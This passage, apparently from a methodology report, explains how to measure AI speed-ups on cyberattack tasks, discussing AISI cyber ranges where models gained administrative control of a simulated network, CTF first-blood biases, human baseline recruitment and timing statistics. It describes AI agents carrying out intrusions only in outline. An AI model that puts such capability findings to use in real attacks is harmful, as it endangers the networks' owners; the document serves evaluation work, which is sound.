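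If AI speeds up several steps by different amounts, the evaluator divides each step's share of the original time by that step's speed-up and adds up the results. The overall speed-up is one divided by that sum. Steps without AI have a speed-up of 1. The evaluator also has to include any new work that using AI adds. If a tester in the example spends 6 hours discarding false flaws that the AI reported, the operation takes 68 hours and the speed-up falls to about 1.5.

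The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. When two steps run at the same time, shortening the quicker one may not finish the task any sooner. If the formula is used to calculate labour time, the order of the steps doesn't matter, but f must then be a share of the total labour time.

Waiting can make the speed-up in elapsed time much smaller than the speed-up in labour. Suppose the operation also includes 100 hours in which the team waits for replies or for a maintenance window. The elapsed time falls from 200 hours to 162, a speed-up of 1.2, while the labour speed-up is still 1.6. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the time attacks take among the defender's advantages. It also considers the idea that cyber conflict moves "at network speed" tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. If so, a speed-up measured correctly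 on a few minutes of tactical work could still greatly overstate the speed-up for the whole campaign.

### Contests, ranges and live networks

CTF challenges are the easiest tasks to obtain, but they leave out the most of what a real attack involves. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a company may have hundreds or thousands of connected machines, and that attackers have to work out which are worth pursuing. A typical CTF challenge has one machine or a few. The player also knows a solution exists, which a real attacker often doesn't.

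AISI once adapted public CTF challenges for its own tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says AISI moved to purpose-built ranges because the challenges lacked realism, had limited complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Ranges restore the long chain of dependent steps, but they usually have no employees and no defenders trying to remove the attacker.

An evaluator can use a live network with the owner's permission, as the study comparing AI agents with professional penetration testers did, but live networks differ from one another. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which teams from the American government's cybersecurity agency attacked two organisations. The teams gained control of the whole network domain in both, but only one organisation's security staff detected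 and contained the first intrusion. The time an attack took on either network would therefore depend partly on its defenders. Live tests are also hard to repeat, because a responsible owner fixes the flaws that the first tester finds.

The table shows how each omission is likely to affect the ratio when the evaluator uses it to describe a real attack.

| What real attacks involve | CTF challenges | Cyber ranges | Live networks | Likely effect of leaving it out |
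|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Absent | Usually absent | Present, but quality varies | Ratio too high if fast, busy agents attract more attention; otherwise unclear |
| Stealth | Rarely matters | Often carries no penalty for failure | Matters if the defenders don't know about the test | Ratio too high |
| Waiting | Absent | Mostly absent | Present, though test deadlines may shorten it | Ratio too high |
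| Coordination between people | Little | Little, if one expert works alone | Present in team tests | Ratio too low |

Deliberate delay also reduces the measured speedup. A person or AI agent that spaces out actions to avoid detection has to wait, however quickly it could choose the next one. Adding the same waiting time to both totals brings their ratio closer to 1. If a person needs 20 hours on a cyber range and an AI system needs 2, the ratio is 10. If each also waits 80 hours, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2.

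Leaving out coordination has the opposite effect. Human teams lose time to handovers, meetings and sleep, and a single agent that does the whole job avoids most of these delays, so timing one expert on a small range understates the agent's advantage. The other omissions probably matter more in long, quiet intrusions, and coordination may matter more in large, hurried ones, so no single correction would suit every claim.

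*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June 2026 case study of the British government's own use of AI in cyber defence, similarly warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. It also warns that high benchmark scores don't necessarily lead to finding and fixing real flaws.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

In The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, the attacker tries to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack's 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and evaluators score a model by how many it reaches. Evaluators could also use the milestones to time people. Recording when each expert reaches each milestone would show which part of the attack takes people longest, and therefore which value of f to use in the formula.

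A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In both ranges the attacker starts with access to the network, so neither can be used to time the break-in. AISI was cautious about the first success on The Last Ones, saying it could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

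Zero Energy, the range with no planted way in, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

AISI defined its cyber range task well. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that each model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems and prove it by recovering a stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. The evaluators gave it only this objective.

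The table gives the results for the two models that succeeded. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

These are strong results. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. However, several test conditions matter when comparing the results with human times. According to Zorz, the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.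 The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, and the goal was narrow.

The range's router was also misconfigured, so the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold. If experts were later timed on a corrected version, they would have to do an extra step, and the ratio would overstate the AI's speed advantage. AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

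Some press coverage supplied its own human time. *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (Benchmark.pl, 2026) contrasts the five hours ChatGPT took to break the security with the months experts spent building it. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Dividing those five months, about 3,650 hours of elapsed time, by the fastest run of 5 hours and 18 minutes gives a "speed-up" of nearly 700. Thesis9 points out that this compares building the test with passing it. A proper ratio would use the time a human needs for the attack.

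Timing a few experts on Zero Energy, with the same starting position and goal as the models, would provide the missing human baseline. AISI describes this range as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely how much harder. Human times on both ranges would also give at least a rough estimate of the difference.

### Errors in selecting tasks

Even realistic tasks can produce a misleading ratio if the evaluator selects them badly. The most damaging mistake is to keep only the tasks that the AI solved. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person 10 hours. The AI finishes four of them in an hour each, then spends 10 hours on each of the other six and fails. It is 10 times faster than the person on the four solved tasks. But a team that tried the AI first on every task and then gave the failures to a person would need 124 hours instead of 100: 4 for the AI's successes, 60 for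 its failures and 60 for the person to redo the failed tasks. The person would still work only 60 hours instead of 100, if nobody had to supervise the AI.

The remedy is to fix the task list before any run, give a dated copy to somebody outside the project, and report every task on it. The evaluator should also write down in advance what would justify leaving out a run. For example, AISI left GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run out of the success rate because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short, but it disclosed the run. Fixing the list late doesn't help much, because an evaluator who tries draft tasks on a model and drops those it can't handle has made the same selection before the official test begins.

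Automatic grading causes a less obvious bias. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a success whenever the flag appeared in the model's command, its output or the result of the command. This is quick and objective, but much of an operation can't be graded this way. A flag can't show whether an attacker chose the most valuable data, or whether a reported flaw deserves an engineer's attention. When AISI searched its own systems for weaknesses, sorting out the important reports was the part that needed its most experienced people. A test that leaves out this work will probably make AI look faster than it is in practice.

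To avoid this, the evaluator should list the steps before deciding how to grade them. Where a computer can't check the output, specialists can judge it without knowing whether a person or an AI system produced it, and the time spent on corrections counts towards the total. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can say what share of the operation's hours the graded steps cover, and calculate the speed-up for the whole operation by assuming a speed-up of 1 (no change) for the rest. Readers can replace this cautious assumption with their own.

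A model trained on a challenge's published solution may reproduce it in minutes, while the people in the baseline have to work it out. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorized solutions could explain part of the 61-point gap, but the newer flaws may also be harder.

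Evaluators can commission new tasks and keep them private, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with their 50 challenges, or use flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Solutions to private tasks may still leak once people have attempted them. Models and human experts should have the same access to outside material during the test. AISI gave the models no internet access in the Zero Energy runs, so experts timed for comparison would also have to work offline, or the evaluator would have to rerun the models with access.

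Some tasks mainly reward enumeration, which means checking a very large number of possibilities. Suppose the task is to find one password among 10,000 files. Opening each file by hand for 30 seconds would take 83 hours, so an AI agent that needs 10 minutes would be 500 times faster. But a competent tester would write a short search program and might finish in 40 minutes. The agent would then be only 4 times faster, so most of the 500-fold speedup came from comparing an automated search with a manual one.

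People in the baseline should have the scanners, scripts and other tools they normally use. It also helps to label the enumeration tasks before the test and report their speedup ratio separately, since a few of them can dominate an average. The test should still include these tasks, because real attackers do search through large amounts of material, but their weight in the result should match their share of the operation.

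That share is hard to know unless the tasks come from a stated population. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks that AISI uses, covering skills such as cryptography and web exploitation at four levels of difficulty. AISI says that the tasks represent only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks, so an average over the suite describes only those tasks.

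To test a claim about intrusions in general, an evaluator could take every intrusion that an incident-response company investigated in a given year, divide each into steps, and draw steps at random from every stage. The evaluator would then weight each stage by the hours it took. The 12,000 cases behind the DeepMind framework are all attempts to use AI, so they can't show how common each step is in attacks generally. An incident-response company's records contain only intrusions that somebody noticed, so they probably under-represent slow and careful attackers, and therefore the hours of waiting and concealment that AI does least to shorten.

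## Choosing the people to compare with

After choosing the tasks, the evaluator has to decide whose time to measure. Two competent people can take very different amounts of time to do the same job, so this choice can change a speed-up ratio more than tenfold even if every measurement is accurate.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a gap of this size on its own software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used five real problems from one of METR's internal code repositories, with one divided into two tasks. The repository's maintainers recorded how long they took to fix each one. Outside contractors also attempted the tasks, and maintainers scored the results from 0 to 1, as if reviewing a proposed change to the code. The paper gives contractors' times for four tasks.

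| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Contractor ÷ maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 | 16.2 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| One half of the divided problem | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 |

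METR describes the gap as 5 to 18 times. For the statistical task, the true gap is probably larger than the table shows. A score of 0.25 means the maintainers would have required changes before accepting the work, so the contractor's 113 minutes did not produce work as finished as the maintainer's 20 minutes did.

The contractors were probably not beginners, since the people METR hires for its tests have about five years of relevant experience on average. But these contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques this repository used. An AI system that fixed the "file not found" error in 5 minutes would be 16 times as fast as the contractor but no faster than the maintainer.

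An attacker who breaks into an unfamiliar network is in roughly the contractor's position. A dishonest employee, or a group that has already spent months inside the network, is closer to the maintainer. We can't estimate how large the gap would be in a security test from four pairs of times from one software project, but they suggest that "an experienced professional" is too vague a description of the person whose time is used as the baseline.

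### Matching the people to the attacker

An evaluator should recruit people who resemble the attacker in the misuse claim being tested. AI companies' safety policies often make this difficult. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies and found that five didn't describe a cyber attacker. Microsoft's refers to a "low-skilled actor", so an evaluator would have to guess whom to recruit. Magic's is specific enough to recruit from. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing on the attack.

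Meta's policy refers to what expert teams would need a month or more, on average, to find. Applying that standard requires a human baseline, and the result could change with the size of the team and what its members already know.

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run an evaluation, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND's work on the theft of AI models already contains such descriptions. One of its five attacker levels is a single person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. An evaluator can use that description to decide whom to hire, how long to give them and how much to spend on the AI side.

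In industry, a qualified worker is someone who has practised the job and is representative of the people who do it. This definition has to be interpreted differently for each kind of attacker.

| Attacker in the claim | People to time | What "qualified" means |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | People with a stated education and no security training | Able to use the permitted tools, but new to the task |
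| Competent professional | Working testers who have never seen the target | Practised on similar targets |
| Specialist who knows the target | The system's own staff, or testers who have had time to study it | Familiar with this particular system |
| Team | People who already work together | Has the necessary skills between its members and an agreed division of work |

The novice row departs furthest from factory practice, which excludes beginners. Here the evaluator wants to measure the beginner's slow first attempt, so substituting experts because they are more likely to finish would change the question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of experts who already perform a task almost perfectly. AI can't raise their scores, so the study finds no effect, but this result doesn't show what AI would do for people with less skill. The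 experts' times might still fall, which is one reason to record times as well as scores.

A specialist can finish a task quickly because of earlier hours of study. Suppose somebody spends 40 hours learning how a product works and then needs 2 hours to attack each organisation that uses it. Including preparation, a single attack takes 42 hours, while twenty attacks take an average of 4 hours each. The evaluator should report preparation time separately, so that readers can divide it by the number of targets in the claim.

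A team can also achieve things that none of its members would alone. In the study of AI agents and penetration testers, ten professionals tested the same university network separately. They found 49 different valid vulnerabilities between them, but nobody found more than 13. An evaluator may be able to fairly compare an AI system that runs several agents in parallel with one person if the claim is about labour, but has to time a team if the claim is that AI replaces one.

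### First-blood times

Recruiting and timing people is expensive, so evaluators often use existing records. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* notes that CTF collections such as Cybench, a widely used public test, take their human baselines partly from first-blood times.

A first-blood time is the shortest of many times, so it depends on how many teams tried. If S(t) is the probability that one team takes longer than t, and n teams of similar ability start together and work independently, then

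probability that the fastest team takes longer than t = S(t)^n

Suppose the median team needs 10 hours and about two-thirds of teams take between 5 and 20 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that human times on their tasks were roughly log-normal, meaning the logarithms of the times form a bell-shaped curve. Assuming the teams' times are also log-normal, the table shows the typical first-blood time and what it implies about an AI system that takes one hour.

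| Teams trying | Typical first-blood time | Speed-up ratio for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 10 |
| 10 | 3.5 hours | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 hours | 1.1 |

The challenge, the AI system and the typical team are the same in every row. Only the number of entrants changes.

The bias can also go in the other direction, as it probably did for the very easy Hack The Box challenges with first-blood times of several days. An evaluator who uses first-blood times therefore needs to know how many teams were competing and when they started. An AI system that beats the first-blood time in a busy contest has beaten every team there. That is good evidence of how it compares with the best human performance, but much weaker evidence of how much time AI would save an ordinary attacker.

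An evaluator who has a contest's full records doesn't have to rely on the fastest team. Hack The Box rates a challenge's difficulty by how long the median participant takes from first opening it to submitting the flag. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* used this kind of timing for Cyber Apocalypse, a contest that 8,129 human teams entered. The paper estimated the length of task that AI could complete half the time, then repeated the calculation with different shares of the top teams counted as experts. The estimates changed but stayed within the same order of magnitude. Publishing such a range is better than reporting the estimate for only one group.

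The choice of team also changes the measured speed-up among the leading teams. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), a paper by the developers of the CAI agents, reports that their agent reached 10,000 points in 5.42 hours in a contest on the security of industrial equipment. The fastest human team took 9.8 minutes longer, which gives a speed-up ratio of 1.03. The team that eventually won took more than 100 minutes longer, which gives a ratio of at least 1.3. A comparison two hours into the contest would have favoured the humans, because one human team had 7,300 points and the agent had 2,900.

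Anthropic reports a similar reversal in an invitation-only contest held in June 2025 for about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges within an hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Evaluators should therefore choose the comparison team and the time of comparison before seeing the scores.

### Contestants who choose their own side

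In NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest held in November 2025, teams with and without AI had the same 72 hours to work on the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the AI agents, so the contest did not test AI working alone.

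At least one challenge was solved by 87 AI-assisted teams and 441 human-only teams. Hack The Box also calculated how often and how quickly teams at different levels solved the challenges, measuring speed by the median time of the teams that solved each one.

| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates, AI-assisted to human-only | Speed-up ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
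| Top 5% | 1.7 | 4.1 |

Among stronger teams, those with AI assistance had a smaller advantage in solving challenges but a larger one in speed. Someone could cite this contest to claim that AI makes security teams four times faster or 1.4 times faster. The 4.1 figure may also be based on only six AI-assisted teams, if Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately.

The overall figure of 1.4 doesn't show the variation among teams. In a press release, Hack The Box says that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average among all teams that solved challenges. Their median could still have been faster if a few AI-assisted teams were very slow, but neither source gives the distribution of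 times needed to check this.

More fundamentally, the teams chose whether to use AI. Those willing to set up an agent for a contest may have been more skilled or better prepared than the rest, in which case some of the 4.1 is due to the people rather than the AI. They may also have included weaker players who hoped the agent would do most of the work, in which case the figures would understate what AI can do for a given team. A randomised trial would avoid this problem.

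Counting only successful teams' times creates another selection effect. If AI helps a weaker team solve a challenge it would otherwise have abandoned, that team's slow time enters the median for AI-assisted teams. A comparable human-only team never finishes, so its time isn't counted. AI can then look slower because it helped more teams succeed.

NeuroGrid is still useful evidence about the teams that entered it. The contest was large, both sides faced the same challenges and time limit, and the best human-only team solved all 36 while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Hack The Box sells security training and concludes that employers should invest in training, so readers would want its underlying data before relying on the exact ratios.

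### A small panel of professionals

The university network study recruited people specifically for the comparison. Its researchers found applicants through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and selected ten after asking about their education, certificates and published discoveries. Each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours on a live network of about 8,000 machines. The payments alone came to $20,000, or $200 an hour for someone who worked ten hours.

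The professionals competed with several AI agents, including two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent system the researchers built. Judges gave each valid finding points for technical complexity and seriousness. The ten professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. The better version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 and came second overall, while the other scored 53.2 and finished behind five of the professionals.

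The person in first place had studied the network from outside before receiving the researchers' machine, which sped up the work, according to the study. Without that participant, ARTEMIS would have come first, so one person's head start determined whether the reported result was that AI had beaten every professional or only nine out of ten.

With only ten people in the panel, the typical professional's score is also very uncertain. The panel's median score was 59. If the ten were a random sample of all penetration testers, the median of that population would lie between the panel's second-lowest and second-highest scores, 26.4 and 90.0, with about 98% confidence. The interval would miss the true median only if at least nine of the ten fell on the same side of it, which has a probability of about 2%. The better version of ARTEMIS scored just above this interval, and the other scored well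 inside it. But the researchers selected the ten from volunteers, so the real uncertainty is greater.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* acknowledges that its sample was too small for reliable statistical tests. The human participants had up to ten hours of active work over four days, although most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The network's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

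The study provides realistic evidence about how much professionals and agents find in ten hours. It doesn't give a speed-up ratio, because nobody had a defined task to finish. To get one, the researchers could have set a common target, such as five valid vulnerabilities of a stated severity, and compared how long each participant took to reach it. For a participant who stopped at four, they would know only that reaching five takes longer than the time that person spent.

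### Which tools the people may use

The evaluator also has to decide whether the people in the baseline can use ordinary software, web search or an earlier AI model. Suppose a tester needs 12 hours for a job with ordinary security software, 6 hours with last year's AI model as well, and 4 hours with a new model. The total effect of AI is 12/4, a speed-up of 3. The marginal effect of the new model, which is what it adds to the AI that people already have, is 6/4, or 1.5. The two are related:

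total effect = effect of the earlier AI × marginal effect of the new model

Here, 3 = 2 × 1.5, so a company that advertises the new model as making testers three times faster is including the speedup that the previous model already provided.

The marginal effect is more relevant to deciding whether to release a model, provided attackers would still have the earlier model anyway. Zhang describes marginal risk similarly, as how much a model raises risk beyond what is already available. The total effect is the relevant one for estimating how much faster attacks have become since before language models.

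An evaluator who measures only the marginal effect of each new model can miss a large cumulative speed-up. If five successive models each make the work 1.3 times faster, none looks alarming by itself, but together they make it 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times faster. An evaluator can guard against this by recording how long people without AI take on a set of tasks, then comparing every new model with those times as well as with its predecessor. The tasks must stay private and unchanged to keep the comparison fair.

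Giving the control group web search is reasonable when the claim concerns novices, who would certainly look things up, and some trials do this. But many search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so the evaluator has to block these answers or describe the baseline as including some AI help.

In its study, METR barred AI tools for one large set of tasks, recorded people's screens and discarded attempts that broke the rule. It allowed AI tools for seven machine-learning research problems, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised the human scores on those problems. The combined results therefore compare AI models partly with people who had no AI tools and partly with people who had them.

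Recent contest records have the same problem, and it is often unlabeled. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 AI agent accounts in its 2026 contest for company security teams, spread across 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25. They submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but that share may not include flags that people submitted from their own accounts with a chatbot's help. *The CTF scene is dead*, an opinion piece by a competitor (2026), argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly.

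The median solve in Hack The Box's company contests came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after it in 2026. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* points out that the data can't show how much of this change is due to AI, because the challenges, the entrants, their preparation and their tools all changed too. The older records are safer for an evaluator who needs a baseline of people working without AI, though some players may have used a chatbot even in 2024.

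### Recruitment, numbers, pay and conditions

Wei and colleagues found existing human baselines lacking in rigour and documentation. Their checklist, based on a review of research on measurement and on AI evaluation, covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. Researchers who kept good records can sometimes correct poor documentation later, but correcting a poor choice of participants means running the study again, so four matters are worth settling before timing anybody.

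The result describes only the kind of people who were recruited, so the evaluator should say where they came from, what qualifications they had to have, and how many dropped out. If slow participants leave early, the remaining times will understate how long the task takes. A brief practical test is a safer check of skill than a questionnaire, because applicants may overrate themselves.

Timing more people gives a more precise estimate of the typical time. In the earlier example, where about two-thirds of times fall between half and double the median, the 95% margin around the typical time is a factor of about 2.2 in either direction with three people, about 1.5 with ten, and about 1.3 with thirty. METR's longer tasks average roughly three successful human attempts each. That is too few for a precise estimate on any single task, but random errors partly cancel out when a result combines many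 tasks. Combining tasks doesn't remove a bias that affects everybody, such as contractors' unfamiliarity with the material.

The pay scheme affects how participants work. METR offered contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. But a contractor who met a hard task could earn more by guessing, or by giving up and moving on to another, and Kwa and colleagues think this caused some of the failures. A flat fee, like the $2,000 in the university study, removes that temptation but gives people no financial reason to hurry. An hourly rate with a bonus for accepted work would reward persistence but might encourage people to work slowly. A small pilot can show whether participants respond to the chosen scheme in unexpected ways.

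Equal conditions mean both sides have the same starting information, goal, time limit and access. The university researchers gave people and agents the same type of virtual machine and counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's sixteen-hour runs. Some differences remained because people and agents use computers differently. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical remote-control page that ARTEMIS had trouble operating. Using text commands, ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page. If the claim is about what current agents can do, the result should include the effects of these differences, but an evaluator should report them because a better interface could quickly remove them.

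Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, authors should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, authors should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. If they rely on expert judgement instead, they should briefly describe how they obtained it.

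## Timing human attempts and handling failures

One attempt at a task can produce several different times. Suppose a security tester opens the instructions at 9:00, starts work at 9:20, takes lunch from 12:00 to 13:00, submits a wrong answer at 14:00 and submits the right one at 15:00. The attempt took 6 hours by the clock, 5 hours without lunch, and 4 hours 40 minutes without lunch or reading time. If the rules allow only one answer, the attempt is a failure after 4 hours without lunch. The evaluator should therefore write the timing and submission rules before anyone starts.

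### A timing protocol

The table gives one workable set of rules for timing a person who works alone.

| Decision | Rule | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The clock starts when the person opens the instructions, after a practice task on the same system | When the person opened the instructions and when the work began |
| Pauses | Breaks stop the labour clock but not the elapsed clock | The start, end and reason for each pause |
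| Finish | The clock stops at the first answer that meets the written criterion, and a wrong answer doesn't stop it | Every answer, and the time somebody spent checking it |
| Pay | An hourly rate for time worked, topped up to the full time limit on success | The terms, including any bonus |
| Giving up | Allowed after a minimum time | The time spent, and whether the person was stuck, interrupted, underqualified or stopped by a technical fault |
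| Time limit | About three times the expected typical time | How many people reached it |

Under this pay rule, with an eight-hour limit, someone who succeeds after two hours is paid for eight, and someone who gives up after two hours is paid for two. Nobody earns more by working slowly, and people gain financially from quitting early only if they have other paid work to do. The rule is expensive, and it rewards lucky guesses, so if a task has only a few possible answers, the evaluator needs to limit the number of guesses for both people and AI.

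Software can handle much of the record-keeping. AISI's *Human Agent* describes a tool that puts a person in the same computing environment as an AI model, with the same scoring. The participant types commands to start or stop the clock, leave a note, submit an answer or quit. The written instructions must describe the task completely. They often don't, because evaluators tend to put some details in the model's prompt instead. AISI had to rewrite one set of CTF challenges for this reason.

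The tool can also let people check a possible answer before submitting it. An evaluator who turns this on should give the model the same help. If a participant quits, the tool submits a blank answer, which will normally score as wrong. The evaluator therefore has to keep the time as well as the score, to tell somebody who left after ten minutes from somebody who worked all day and got the answer wrong.

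By default, the tool records the participant's terminal, the window for typing commands. This misses anything they look up in a browser on their own computer. If a participant stops the clock and keeps reading, only a recording of the whole screen will show it.

If people judge the finished work and their scores are inconsistent, when a task counts as finished also depends partly on who reviews it. When METR asked people to score fixes to its own software, scores from different maintainers had correlations of 88–91%, while those from contractors had correlations of only 50–60%.

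### How METR timed its contractors

In METR's study, Kwa and colleagues took most of the longer tasks from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Contractors worked in the same environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens and audio. According to its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR asks people to finish as quickly as possible and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents.

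METR kept 286 successful HCAST attempts out of about 460. It discarded the others because they failed, broke a rule, or were on tasks outside the study.

Staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A recorded time of 10 minutes might therefore include 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of work on the problem. If an AI system did the task in 1 minute, it would be 10 times as fast as the person with this overhead included, and 2.5 to 7.5 times as fast without it.

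Some of this overhead belongs in the baseline, such as the time spent understanding the target, because a real attacker has to do that too. Time spent learning the evaluator's submission system should be excluded, since attackers don't have to use it. A practice task removes most of that time, and separate timestamps let readers subtract the rest. The recordings also showed people spending over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. That time should count, because professionals also look things up in their ordinary work.

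METR built a separate web application to time 66 tasks that lasted only seconds. Its usual set-up added seconds or tens of seconds to each timing, which would have been too much error for a two-second task. The application started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person chose an answer.

For its open-ended machine-learning research problems, METR fixed the time at eight hours and measured the quality of the results. This design suits work that has no natural end, and nobody fails to finish, but it doesn't measure how long the work takes. METR assigned each problem a length of eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for AI.

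METR's pay scheme, which could reward contractors for abandoning a hard task, lowered their success rates. Kwa and colleagues calculated the task length at which the contractors succeeded half the time. They would have expected about eight hours, since METR paid for up to eight hours on a task, but they got about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low.

### Skewed times and the geometric mean

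Times for solving problems usually have a long tail of slow attempts, because there is a limit to how fast anyone can work but one wrong idea can add hours. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of a novice using AI in CTF contests, gives other players' times for comparison. On one challenge they averaged 7.67 hours, with a standard deviation of 9.07 hours. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put about a fifth of the times below zero, so the actual times must be skewed.

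A common explanation is that the causes of delay multiply. Someone with half the relevant experience may take twice as long over every step, and an unfamiliar tool may make each step another 50% longer. When many independent factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the sum tends towards a normal distribution. The times are then log-normal, which is roughly the pattern Kwa and colleagues found.

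For such data, evaluators often use the geometric mean. To calculate it, they multiply the n times together and take the nth root:

geometric mean = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

If two experts take 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean of their times is 4 hours, which is twice the faster time and half the slower one. The arithmetic mean is 5 hours. When times are log-normal, the geometric mean estimates the median, the time that half of people beat. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly because it predicted AI models' success better than the arithmetic mean did.

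The arithmetic mean time is the right figure for a budget. A company that gives 100 similar jobs to such experts will pay for about 100 times the mean, because it pays for the slow attempts too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks authors to justify their choice if they summarize human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model.

In January 2026, METR estimated that arithmetic means would have made its human times about 25% longer. This gives a rough idea of how much people differ. If times are log-normal and σ is the standard deviation of their natural logarithms, then

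arithmetic mean ÷ geometric mean = e^(σ²/2)

A ratio of 1.25 gives σ = √(2 × ln 1.25), or about 0.67. About two-thirds of people would then take between half and double the typical time.

With four timings, the standard error of the average logarithm is 0.67/√4, or about 0.33. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 0.65, or a factor of e^0.65 ≈ 1.9. A geometric mean of 4 hours from four people is compatible with a true value from about 2.1 to 7.7 hours. If the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from the same four times instead of assuming 0.67, the factor rises to nearly 3. The sample-size formula from factory time study, applied to logarithms, gives 35 people for a margin of 25%.

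The true spread is probably larger than 0.67, because the two means are identical for tasks where METR had only one successful timing, and those tasks lower the 25% figure.

### What a failed attempt shows

Suppose ten experts attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Six finish, in 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours, and four are still working when the time runs out. Those four attempts are censored, meaning we know that the task takes these people more than eight hours but not how much more.

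If the evaluator drops the four experts who failed, the geometric mean is 2.6 hours, although only three of the ten finished that quickly. Dropping them removes the slowest 40% of the group, and the mean would still be 2.6 hours if forty people had failed instead of four.

A survival curve includes failed attempts by showing the share of people who have not yet finished at each moment. Here it starts at 100% and falls to 90% after one hour, 70% after two, 60% after three, 50% after four and 40% after six, then stays there until the eight-hour limit. The area under the curve up to that limit is 5.0 hours, which is the mean time within the limit. Counting each failure as 8 hours gives the same figure: (18 + 32)/10 = 5.0.

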